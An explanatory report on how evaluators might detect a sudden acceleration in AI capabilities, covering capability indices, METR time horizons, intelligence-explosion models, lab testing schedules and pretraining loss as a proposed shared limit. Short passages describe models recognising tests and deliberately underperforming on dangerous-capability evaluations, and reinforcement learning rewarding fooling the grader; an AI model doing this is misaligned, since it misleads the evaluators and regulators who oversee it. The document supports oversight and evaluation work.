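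Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of pace within two to three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. They set the detection threshold at a doubling, so the real acceleration in 2024, to 1.95 times the earlier pace, would have narrowly missed it.

### The records of 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, beating the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A trend line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini's score of 136.6 in September 2024 reaches about 167 by that date, so Fable 5.2 was about 7 points, or six months, ahead of the trend.

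Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is "just one data point". About a week later, Epoch AI added a second, reporting in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Two companies reaching the same level makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't show that better methods were responsible.

People had a similar argument about Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring. Anthropic's internal version of the index showed six months of progress in two months, while an outside conversion to Epoch AI's scale put Mythos on trend. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four explanations: chance or catching up with competitors, an unusually large training run, general skills that carry over to longer tasks, and AI speeding up Anthropic's own research. Todd finds the first two most plausible. Mythos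 cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger and, if so, that much of the gain came from more compute.

The same doubt applies to Fable 5.2. McCandlish gave no training compute figure for it, so outsiders can't say how much of the 7 points came from software.

### Human working time as a scale

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale that is easier to interpret. For METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), people with the right expertise worked through a set of software and reasoning tasks while researchers timed them. AI models then attempted the same tasks. The longer a task took the experts, the less often the models succeeded, and a simple curve describes the pattern:

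success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human expert, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose h is 10 hours and β is 0.6. The model then completes 50% of ten-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, so its horizon at an 80% success rate is only one hour. The horizon is measured in the human expert's time, and the model itself may finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

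METR first found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. A 2026 update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth on the updated version at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The post forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

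ECI scores and time horizons agree fairly well. When converted to ECI points, Ho and colleagues' comparison implies that each additional point corresponds to a time horizon about 17% longer, so a 14-point increase corresponds to a roughly ninefold longer horizon. But the two scales cover many of the same models and similar skills, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. A consistent error as large as the normal variation between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The rate matters more than the level for detecting a jump, so this is mostly good news. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger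 experts, which could distort the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler needs more data from METR to test this.

The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always make it harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model family that improved steadily would seem to jump as its time horizon passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

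Results on METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly than the projections. A jump on these scales could therefore be much smaller in practice.

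### When the tests run out

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, became hard to use just as progress seemed to speed up. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, says the task set had few very long tasks and researchers had often guessed how long those would take a person. Todd estimates that Mythos then reached about 40 hours, which is longer than the longest task in the set, at 30 hours.

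FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly a test can go from too hard to too easy. The best score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Ordinary progress could explain most of this apparent leap from 5% to 97.6%. Over the same fourteen months, the highest ECI score rose by about 21.5 points, from about 147.5 to 169, while the trend would predict 16. In Epoch AI's formula, a slope of 0.31 is enough for a 21.5-point gain to produce the whole rise. With the same slope, another 20 points would raise the test score only to 99.99%, so the test would hardly register even a much bigger jump.

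Combining benchmarks delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. A model that suddenly scored above 90% on nearly everything would have no ECI score until someone tested it on harder benchmarks. A new benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate while every model does badly on it, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty.

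METR responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results and METR's own capability index, the MCI, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Some of these abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

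These tasks are expensive to use as a regular measure. Experts may need days or weeks to establish how long a person takes on a long task, and people have to grade work that software can't check. But the tasks are important because they could reveal breakthroughs that would hardly affect scores on coding problems, such as one in choosing research directions.

### Weak tests and models that recognise them

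Weak elicitation, such as a poor prompt or the wrong tools, is most likely to hide a jump that depends on new ways of running a model, since testers may not yet know how to use them well. Conversely, if testers improve their tools between two releases, the newer model may appear to have jumped when the older one would have gained almost as much with the same tools. The ECI may be prone to this error because much of its data comes from outside sources that tested models under different conditions. Retesting the older model with the new tools would correct for it.

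Training can also distort the results if a developer trains a model to do well on popular benchmarks without making it much more useful elsewhere. Models may recognise a test from its style or artificial setting and behave differently than they would in real use. A model that deliberately did worse on tests of dangerous skills could hide a jump in the abilities regulators care about most.

Testers can keep their questions private, make tasks resemble real work and compare the results with how a model performs for its users. They can also fine-tune a model on similar tasks, which may bring out abilities it wasn't showing. Fine-tuning the leading closed models takes more access than ordinary customers have.

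### Unreleased models and public surprises

Even a perfect test of released models would miss a jump in an internal model, such as the November one in Kaplan's charts. Some released models are also missing from the public series. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR sometimes measures models late or skips them because its capacity is limited.

Companies occasionally announce results that show outsiders some of what their private models can do. Anthropic (2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model, with no human input, had found the core of an algorithm that refuted a long-standing assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is. The public indices had no score for that model.

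Such results are weak evidence of a jump, though. Companies announce the problems their models solve, but outsiders rarely learn how many other problems the companies tried or how much computing power each success took. An older model might have succeeded with the same computing power. People may also have contributed a lot. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided Claude towards its proof of the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, it "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

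A surprising result is more informative when outsiders can repeat it. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Epoch AI's researchers found in November 2026 that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, could build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Other testers could give older models the same task and budget to find out whether the ability is new.

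## How fast a software-driven jump could be and how often to test

How often to test depends on how much progress could happen between tests. On a fixed stock of chips, that depends partly on whether people or AI do the research. While people do most of it, making models more efficient adds little research labor. Once AI can do all of it, each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which can find the next gain sooner. But good ideas get harder to find, so progress could either speed up or die away.

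### When progress feeds on itself

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates this with a simple model. A lab's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

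Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each comes sooner than the last. This is a software intelligence explosion. The threshold for acceleration is exactly twice as many papers for each doubling as for the one before, which would keep the pace constant.

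Outside this example, the model measures returns to research with a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If S is the level of software and X is the total effort,

S ∝ X^r

When AI does the research on fixed hardware, the effort added each month is proportional to S. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. In the paper-writing example, r is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

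The table shows how much r matters if the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Total software gain after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 4× |
| 1 | the same | 8× |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | about 68× |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | no finite value, since the equation reaches infinity at 2.7 months |

Physical limits would eventually stop software progress, but Forethought estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that training efficiency could improve by about twelve orders of magnitude before then.

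Progress could be fast for a while even as it slows. With r at 0.7, the first five doublings would take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which is a roughly thirtyfold gain in under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is perhaps similar to the recent yearly improvement in leading systems from hardware and software together.

The starting point of one month per doubling in efficiency is a guess. One estimate is that efficiency doubled about every six months when people did the research, and that AI researchers could cut this to a month or two. The chips used to train a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, so the speed-up could be much smaller at first.

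### The evidence on r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. For example, across many kinds of algorithm, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the US grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson warn against relying on this estimate much.

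Epoch AI made a more careful estimate for image recognition, using the number of researchers in the field as its measure of effort. It found an r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

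Eth and Davidson adjust these figures upwards because the figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after pretraining, each of which might as much as double r. Their best guess is that r is now between about 1 and 4. These adjustments are largely a matter of judgement. The image recognition estimate would also be too high if some of the progress came from more computing rather than more researchers.

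The most important objection to the model is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Throughout the period these estimates are based on, the computing available for experiments grew every year. If the number of chips stopped growing, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Software progress could speed up even with a fixed number of chips. Better training methods reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop failing ones early. They could also focus on prompting and scaffolding, which need little computing. Small experiments can be informative about large models. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing.

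The GPT-4 example shows that a lab can predict how a known training method will behave at a larger scale. The argument also depends on small experiments revealing new methods that help only large models, which the example doesn't show. That is a serious gap if most gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

To allow for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r to between about 0.5 and 2. That range includes 1, so progress might or might not accelerate. Forethought cites another estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance of acceleration at about 50% if regulation or other human bottlenecks don't get in the way.

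### The time for one cycle

Training a new leading model also takes time, about three months according to Forethought, though post-training is much quicker. If each generation of AI takes months to train, having more researchers helps less.

Eth and Davidson reply that a lab could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If methods became 30 times as efficient, the lab could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still get ten times as much effective compute from it. If the lab could keep doing this, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

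The philosopher Toby Ord considers the time per cycle central. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he points out that equations like the one above assume each improvement instantly speeds up the search for the next. In reality, capability rises in steps, each at the end of a cycle of research and training. If a cycle always takes three months, only four fit into a year. Capability can still grow very fast, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each cycle adds.

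For that to happen, the cycles must shrink quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. If each cycle takes half as long as the last, starting at 3 months, the total never exceeds six months. But if the nth cycle takes 3/n months (3, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and so on), the total grows without limit, so there is no such point.

Ord thinks cycles probably can't get arbitrarily short. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements unless the underlying model also changed. Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up while AI shortened the cycles, settle at a faster steady rate once the cycles could get no shorter, and eventually level off.

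A lower limit on cycle time wouldn't by itself prevent very fast progress. If each cycle took a month and made software twice as good, software would improve about 4,000-fold a year. Ord also notes that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would fit ten years of progress at the human-only pace into each year.

If Ord is right, testers also can't conclude from a short period of accelerating growth that capability is heading towards infinity. Suppose a measure of capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This is faster than exponential growth, but the pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity. Measuring r over a short period isn't enough either, because r could change later. Ord therefore suggests requiring frontier labs to report their current cycle times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

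Cycle times would also help testers plan tests. If tests are six months apart, a lab with three-month cycles produces two generations between them, while a lab with two-week cycles produces thirteen. Testers can notice that progress has sped up without knowing whether an explosion is coming.

### How long a faster pace takes to show

The highest ECI score has been rising 14 points a year. If that doubles to 28, the score will be 14 × T points above the old trend after T years.

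Measurement error determines when that gap becomes noticeable. Assume a standard error of 2 points, which is about what Epoch AI's published range for Claude Fable 5 implies. If testers look for a gap of two standard errors, or 4 points, then

14 × T = 4, so T ≈ 0.29 years, or about 3.4 months

The same calculation works for other speeds:

| New pace compared with the old | Time until the gap reaches 4 points | Points gained in six months | Points gained in one month |
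|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 6.9 months | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 2× | 3.4 months | 14 | 2.3 |
| 3× | 1.7 months | 21 | 3.5 |
| 10× | 12 days | 70 | 12 |

A bigger acceleration becomes noticeable sooner, but capabilities can also improve much more before the next scheduled test. At twice the old pace, they could rise by up to 14 points between six-monthly tests, as much as they previously rose in a year. At ten times the old pace, they could rise by as much as they previously did in five years.

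The 3.4-month estimate is optimistic. When the true gap is exactly 4 points, a single test has an even chance of showing a gap at least that large, because measurement error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. For a 95% chance, the true gap must reach about 7.3 points, which takes a little over six months at twice the old pace. The calculation also assumes the old trend is known exactly.

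The testing schedule adds delay. If the pace doubles three months before a six-monthly test, scores at that test will be only 3.5 points above the old trend. Testers could easily dismiss that gap and miss the change until the next test, nine months after it began. By then the best models would have gained 21 points.

Reducing a test's standard error shortens the delay proportionally. With a standard error of 1 point, the gap passes two standard errors after 1.7 months. Repeating the test with new questions can reduce the standard error, but it won't remove errors that every version shares, such as a focus on skills that have improved unusually fast.

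### What should prompt a new test

A fixed interval is the simplest rule, and an outsider can easily check whether a lab has followed it. But it doesn't get shorter when progress speeds up. In 2025, Anthropic combined an interval with a measure of progress. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, staff first ran a preliminary assessment. They then carried out a comprehensive one if either

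- the model did notably better on automated tests in risky areas than the last model to have a comprehensive assessment, which Anthropic defined as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of bringing out its abilities had accumulated.

The officer in charge of the policy could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

The effective compute rule requires testing sooner when efficiency improves faster. If training compute stays the same and efficiency rises tenfold a year, a fourfold increase in effective compute takes about seven months. If efficiency rises a hundredfold a year, it takes less than four. Anthropic used calendar time for fine-tuning improvements because it had no precise way to estimate their effect. If a big advance in post-training came early in the six months, only the automated tests or the officer's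 judgement would therefore bring the comprehensive assessment forward.

An earlier version of the EU's code, quoted in Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”*, similarly gave every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute as an example of a milestone for assessing risks. The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) leaves out those numbers. Companies that sign the code choose their own trigger points for "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, and have to justify them. They can base these points on time, training compute, stages of development, who can use the model, inference compute, or the model's tools and access. This flexibility lets a lab respond to gains that don't come from more training compute, but a lab could also set its trigger points too far apart.

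The code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. The company must repeat the relevant parts if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include further post-training, new tools and more inference compute. If the company deliberately changes a model on the market, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the change.

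A company's most capable models on the market also have a fallback deadline of six months. It doesn't apply if a model's abilities haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed.

These rules are weaker for a model that stays inside the company. The lighter evaluations apply during development, but the full assessment isn't automatically due until the company prepares to sell the model. Before then, the company could spend months using a much better model for its own research, which is when a feedback loop would begin.

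Anthropic's current framework, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers more of this period. It requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every public model, plus any internal model that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models already covered. At a minimum, this includes any model it uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model meets this standard. That determination could come some time after staff start using the model.

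The policy also sets a threshold for the pace of progress. Anthropic would consider automated AI research to have reached a dangerous level if overall capabilities improved at twice the normal rate, or Anthropic expected them to, and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Twice that rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year. If compute still grew only threefold, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold.

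By the calculation above, a doubling like this could take three to six months to show up clearly on an index. Anthropic compares the pace with its fastest pace over at least three earlier model generations, which makes a lucky release less likely to count. It can also act on what it expects before the full change appears. Measuring how much its own research has sped up could therefore give an earlier warning than test scores.

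Testing after every major post-training change would cover improvements like the step from GPT-4o to o1, but "major" is hard to define in advance. Compute is a poor guide, since fine-tuning that uses as little of it as Toolformer's can add a lot of capability. Labs also adjust their models constantly, so a full assessment after every change would be impractical. A quick automated test after each training run could show which changes need a closer look.

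First internal use is easier to identify and comes before a model can contribute much to building its successor. But a test at that point can't cover tools or scaffolding that staff add later, so it doesn't replace regular testing.

### Frequent cheap tests and occasional deep ones

Testing more often can make each test worse. Anthropic originally had to test every three months. One round finished three days late because staff wanted more time to bring out what the model could do, according to the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Even with the extra days, some of the evaluations left out basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

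The same log shows how much the schedule depended on smooth progress. The earlier policy called for a safety buffer of six times the effective compute, but staff hadn't designed the tests in one area to establish that buffer, and Anthropic said its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. Anthropic considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale, a condition that a sudden jump would violate.

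The EU's code suggests at least 20 business days for most full evaluations, along with enough staff and computing power to run the tests, repeat them and fix errors that make a model look weaker than it is. If a lab did this every month, evaluators would have no time to improve the tests. Even full evaluations don't always give a clear answer. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

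A lab could instead run a short automated test every month on its strongest internal model and save full evaluations for specific events, such as a model's first internal use, its release, a major new tool or training method, or an unexpectedly high score on the monthly test. Running a full evaluation at least every six months would still help, because the automated test might miss improvements in research judgement or long tasks.

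False alarms would be manageable. If the errors are independent, a monthly test with its alarm threshold set two standard errors above the trend will raise a false alarm about once every four years. Lowering the threshold to one standard error, or 2 points, would catch a doubling in the pace of progress sooner but produce nearly two false alarms a year. The lab could screen out most of those by repeating the test with new questions before committing its evaluators to a month of work. It should also retest an older model with the same tools each time.

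The monthly tests would need to use the lab's latest ways of running the model, which may be expensive. Inference Magazine argues that bringing out a model's abilities now takes significant computing power and time. A lab could keep most of the monthly test small and let the model work for much longer on a few rotating tasks.

Even this schedule might be too slow for the fastest cases. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the fifth takes less than five days, so a full evaluation would be out of date long before it finished. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies commit not to exceed a set pace of software progress, such as five times the recent rate, unless they have strong safeguards.

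At five times the old pace, the ECI gap would reach 4 points after about 26 days. If a full evaluation then took 20 business days, the best models would gain about 10 points, or nine months' progress at the old pace, between the start of the acceleration and the result. A lab that waited for the result before slowing down would need a safety margin at least that large.

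## Pretraining loss as a measure shared by labs

Pretraining loss can give a lab an earlier signal than any of these tests, because staff can measure it while a model is still training. Measuring it also takes no special prompts or tools, so weak elicitation can't hide a gain. In late 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published their loss curves, and OpenAI suggested that labs use the measure to agree on limits.

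### How the measure works

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the start of the sentence, looks up the probability it assigned to the word that actually comes next, and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average over all the tokens. Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 10%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 40%. Then

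loss = (2.30 + 0.69 + 0.92) / 3 = 1.30

Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is 3.7 here. The model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 3.7 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 80%, the loss would fall to 1.07 and the perplexity to 2.9.

Better algorithms and data lower the loss just as a larger training run does. Suppose loss falls by 11% for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and a company trained its last model with 10²⁵ FLOP and got a loss of 0.90. The company could reach 0.80 by using 10²⁶ FLOP, or by making its methods ten times as efficient and using the same 10²⁵ FLOP. A FLOP count would not show the second improvement. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus favours loss over compute for this reason, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

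Loss alone can't show which of the two happened. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP, which would help distinguish the two. Loss also doesn't capture gains from how people run a finished model. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that letting a model reason step by step doesn't lower its perplexity.

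### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The company measures them on a fixed, held-out sample of its own code. It has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would help competitors, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

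These are some of the figures, with the perplexities they imply:

| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

Pachocki doesn't know what those further abilities will be, and warns that labs may not be testing for them. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A falling loss can therefore be a sign that new abilities are coming without showing which ones to test for.

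Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and current methods of checking their behaviour to work less well. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

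The proposal doesn't set the first limit or say who would enforce it. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed it with an essay on 30 November, but The Rupture Brief notes that the essay didn't name an outside verifier either.

### The break in early 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend put the later pace at four to ten times the earlier one.

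The difference matters a lot for planning, because going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace but less than five months at the new one.

One possible explanation is that AI has begun to speed up OpenAI's own research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it fixed the problem, it applied two years of accumulated human research at once, then used its large stock of chips to scale up further. This fits Brockman's description of a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research.

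At the new pace, loss would fall by about 0.12 in the nine months after February. At the old pace, it would have fallen by 0.04 in the previous two years. The average over the whole period would then be about 0.06 a year, which is nearly three times the old pace but much less than seven times. If the backlog explanation is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its saved research and spare computing power. A fall that continued at 0.156 a year through 2027 would be much harder to explain this way.

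Model size could also distort the trend. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart, while GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss than either. If a company releases smaller models for a while and then returns to large ones, its models' loss will suddenly fall even if its methods haven't changed. Release dates can distort the trend too. If two models finish pretraining six months apart but come out three months apart, loss will appear to fall twice as fast as it did.

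Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, partly because OpenAI tested the models on code. Recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss on it could fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov tested open models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the choice of text made little difference to how loss related to capability. This makes Ord's concern less likely to explain the whole break, although OpenAI's models could behave differently. Don't Worry About the Vase also doubts that the break is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

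To choose between these explanations, researchers would need each model's training compute, pretraining date, and loss on other kinds of text. Rerunning an older training recipe with the same compute as a new one would add the most information. If the new recipe reached a much lower loss, better methods would explain at least part of the break, though the result wouldn't show whether people or AI had developed them.

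### Why capability scores don't show the same break

The ECI and METR's capability index show no trend break in early 2026. This is surprising, because a model that predicts text better should usually do better on other tasks. Techkoll reports that METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested in a research note on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes.

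Suppose a capability index rises by 14 points a year. In 2025, 12 of those points might come from better use of long reasoning and 2 from better pretraining. In 2026, the split might be 4 and 10. The index would rise at the same pace in both years, but pretraining loss would fall much faster in 2026.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its full reports. The hypothesis fits the earlier comparison of GPT-4o with o3, whose scores differed greatly at almost the same loss. If it is right, a steady trend in a capability index can hide a large change in pretraining when another source of progress slows at the same time. The index would rise faster if that source recovered.

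### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This gives some support to the idea that a stall at OpenAI exaggerated the break, but it doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration at both companies.

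Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three problems with using it as the basis for a limit.

First, loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149.

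The second is that a lab can change its reported loss by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. Under a limit, a lab would want its model to look worse than it is, and this is easy to do. Loss grows without bound as the probability of the correct token approaches zero, so a few very bad predictions can raise the average a lot. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.70. If its developer makes it give the correct token a one-in-a-million probability in 1% of cases, the measured loss rises to about 0.83. At the 2026 pace, the model would look ten months less advanced. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable.

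Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be very easy, but thinks perplexity is otherwise harder to game than most alternatives. That may be true when labs are only tracking progress, but a binding limit gives them a much stronger reason to cheat.

Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which can include fooling the grader. If Ivanov's results for open models carry over to the leading labs, progress under a cap on perplexity would continue at 35% to 75% of its previous pace. Labs could also move computing from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which might reduce the slowdown.

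A cap could also lead to a later jump. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, points out that labs would keep finding better algorithms under the cap and could use them all at once when it ended, much as gw thinks OpenAI did in 2026. A rival that stole the algorithms and ignored the cap could do the same sooner. Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute directly or require delays before deployment.

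Kaplan instead proposes combining measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, oaoage reports. These measures would catch gains that loss misses, but they are harder to calculate and depend more on the judgement of whoever runs the tests. Anthropic offered to share data with OpenAI and others, and Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside labs.

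### Why per-token losses can't be compared

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss on Anthropic's chart is 0.279, less than a third of o3's loss on OpenAI's chart. The two companies tested their models on different code and split text into tokens differently, so the lower loss doesn't mean that Claude predicts text better.

A tokeniser is the program that does the splitting. If it produces shorter tokens, the model makes more predictions for the same text, but each is usually easier. After "choc", for example, "olate" is almost certain. Suppose two models read the same passage:

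| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 0.80 | 200 |
| Model B | 320 | 0.65 | 208 |

Model B has the lower loss per token but is the worse predictor. The total loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the whole passage, so a difference of 8 means that Model A assigned the actual text about 3,000 times the probability that Model B did. To compare passages of different lengths, testers can divide the total loss by the number of characters or bytes. If this passage has 1,000 characters, the losses are 0.200 per character for Model A and 0.208 for Model B, which correctly ranks Model A as the better predictor.

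According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would treat them as more advanced than they are. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal yet and that adjusting for this wouldn't be hard. The adjustment is simple arithmetic if both models' losses are measured on the same text.

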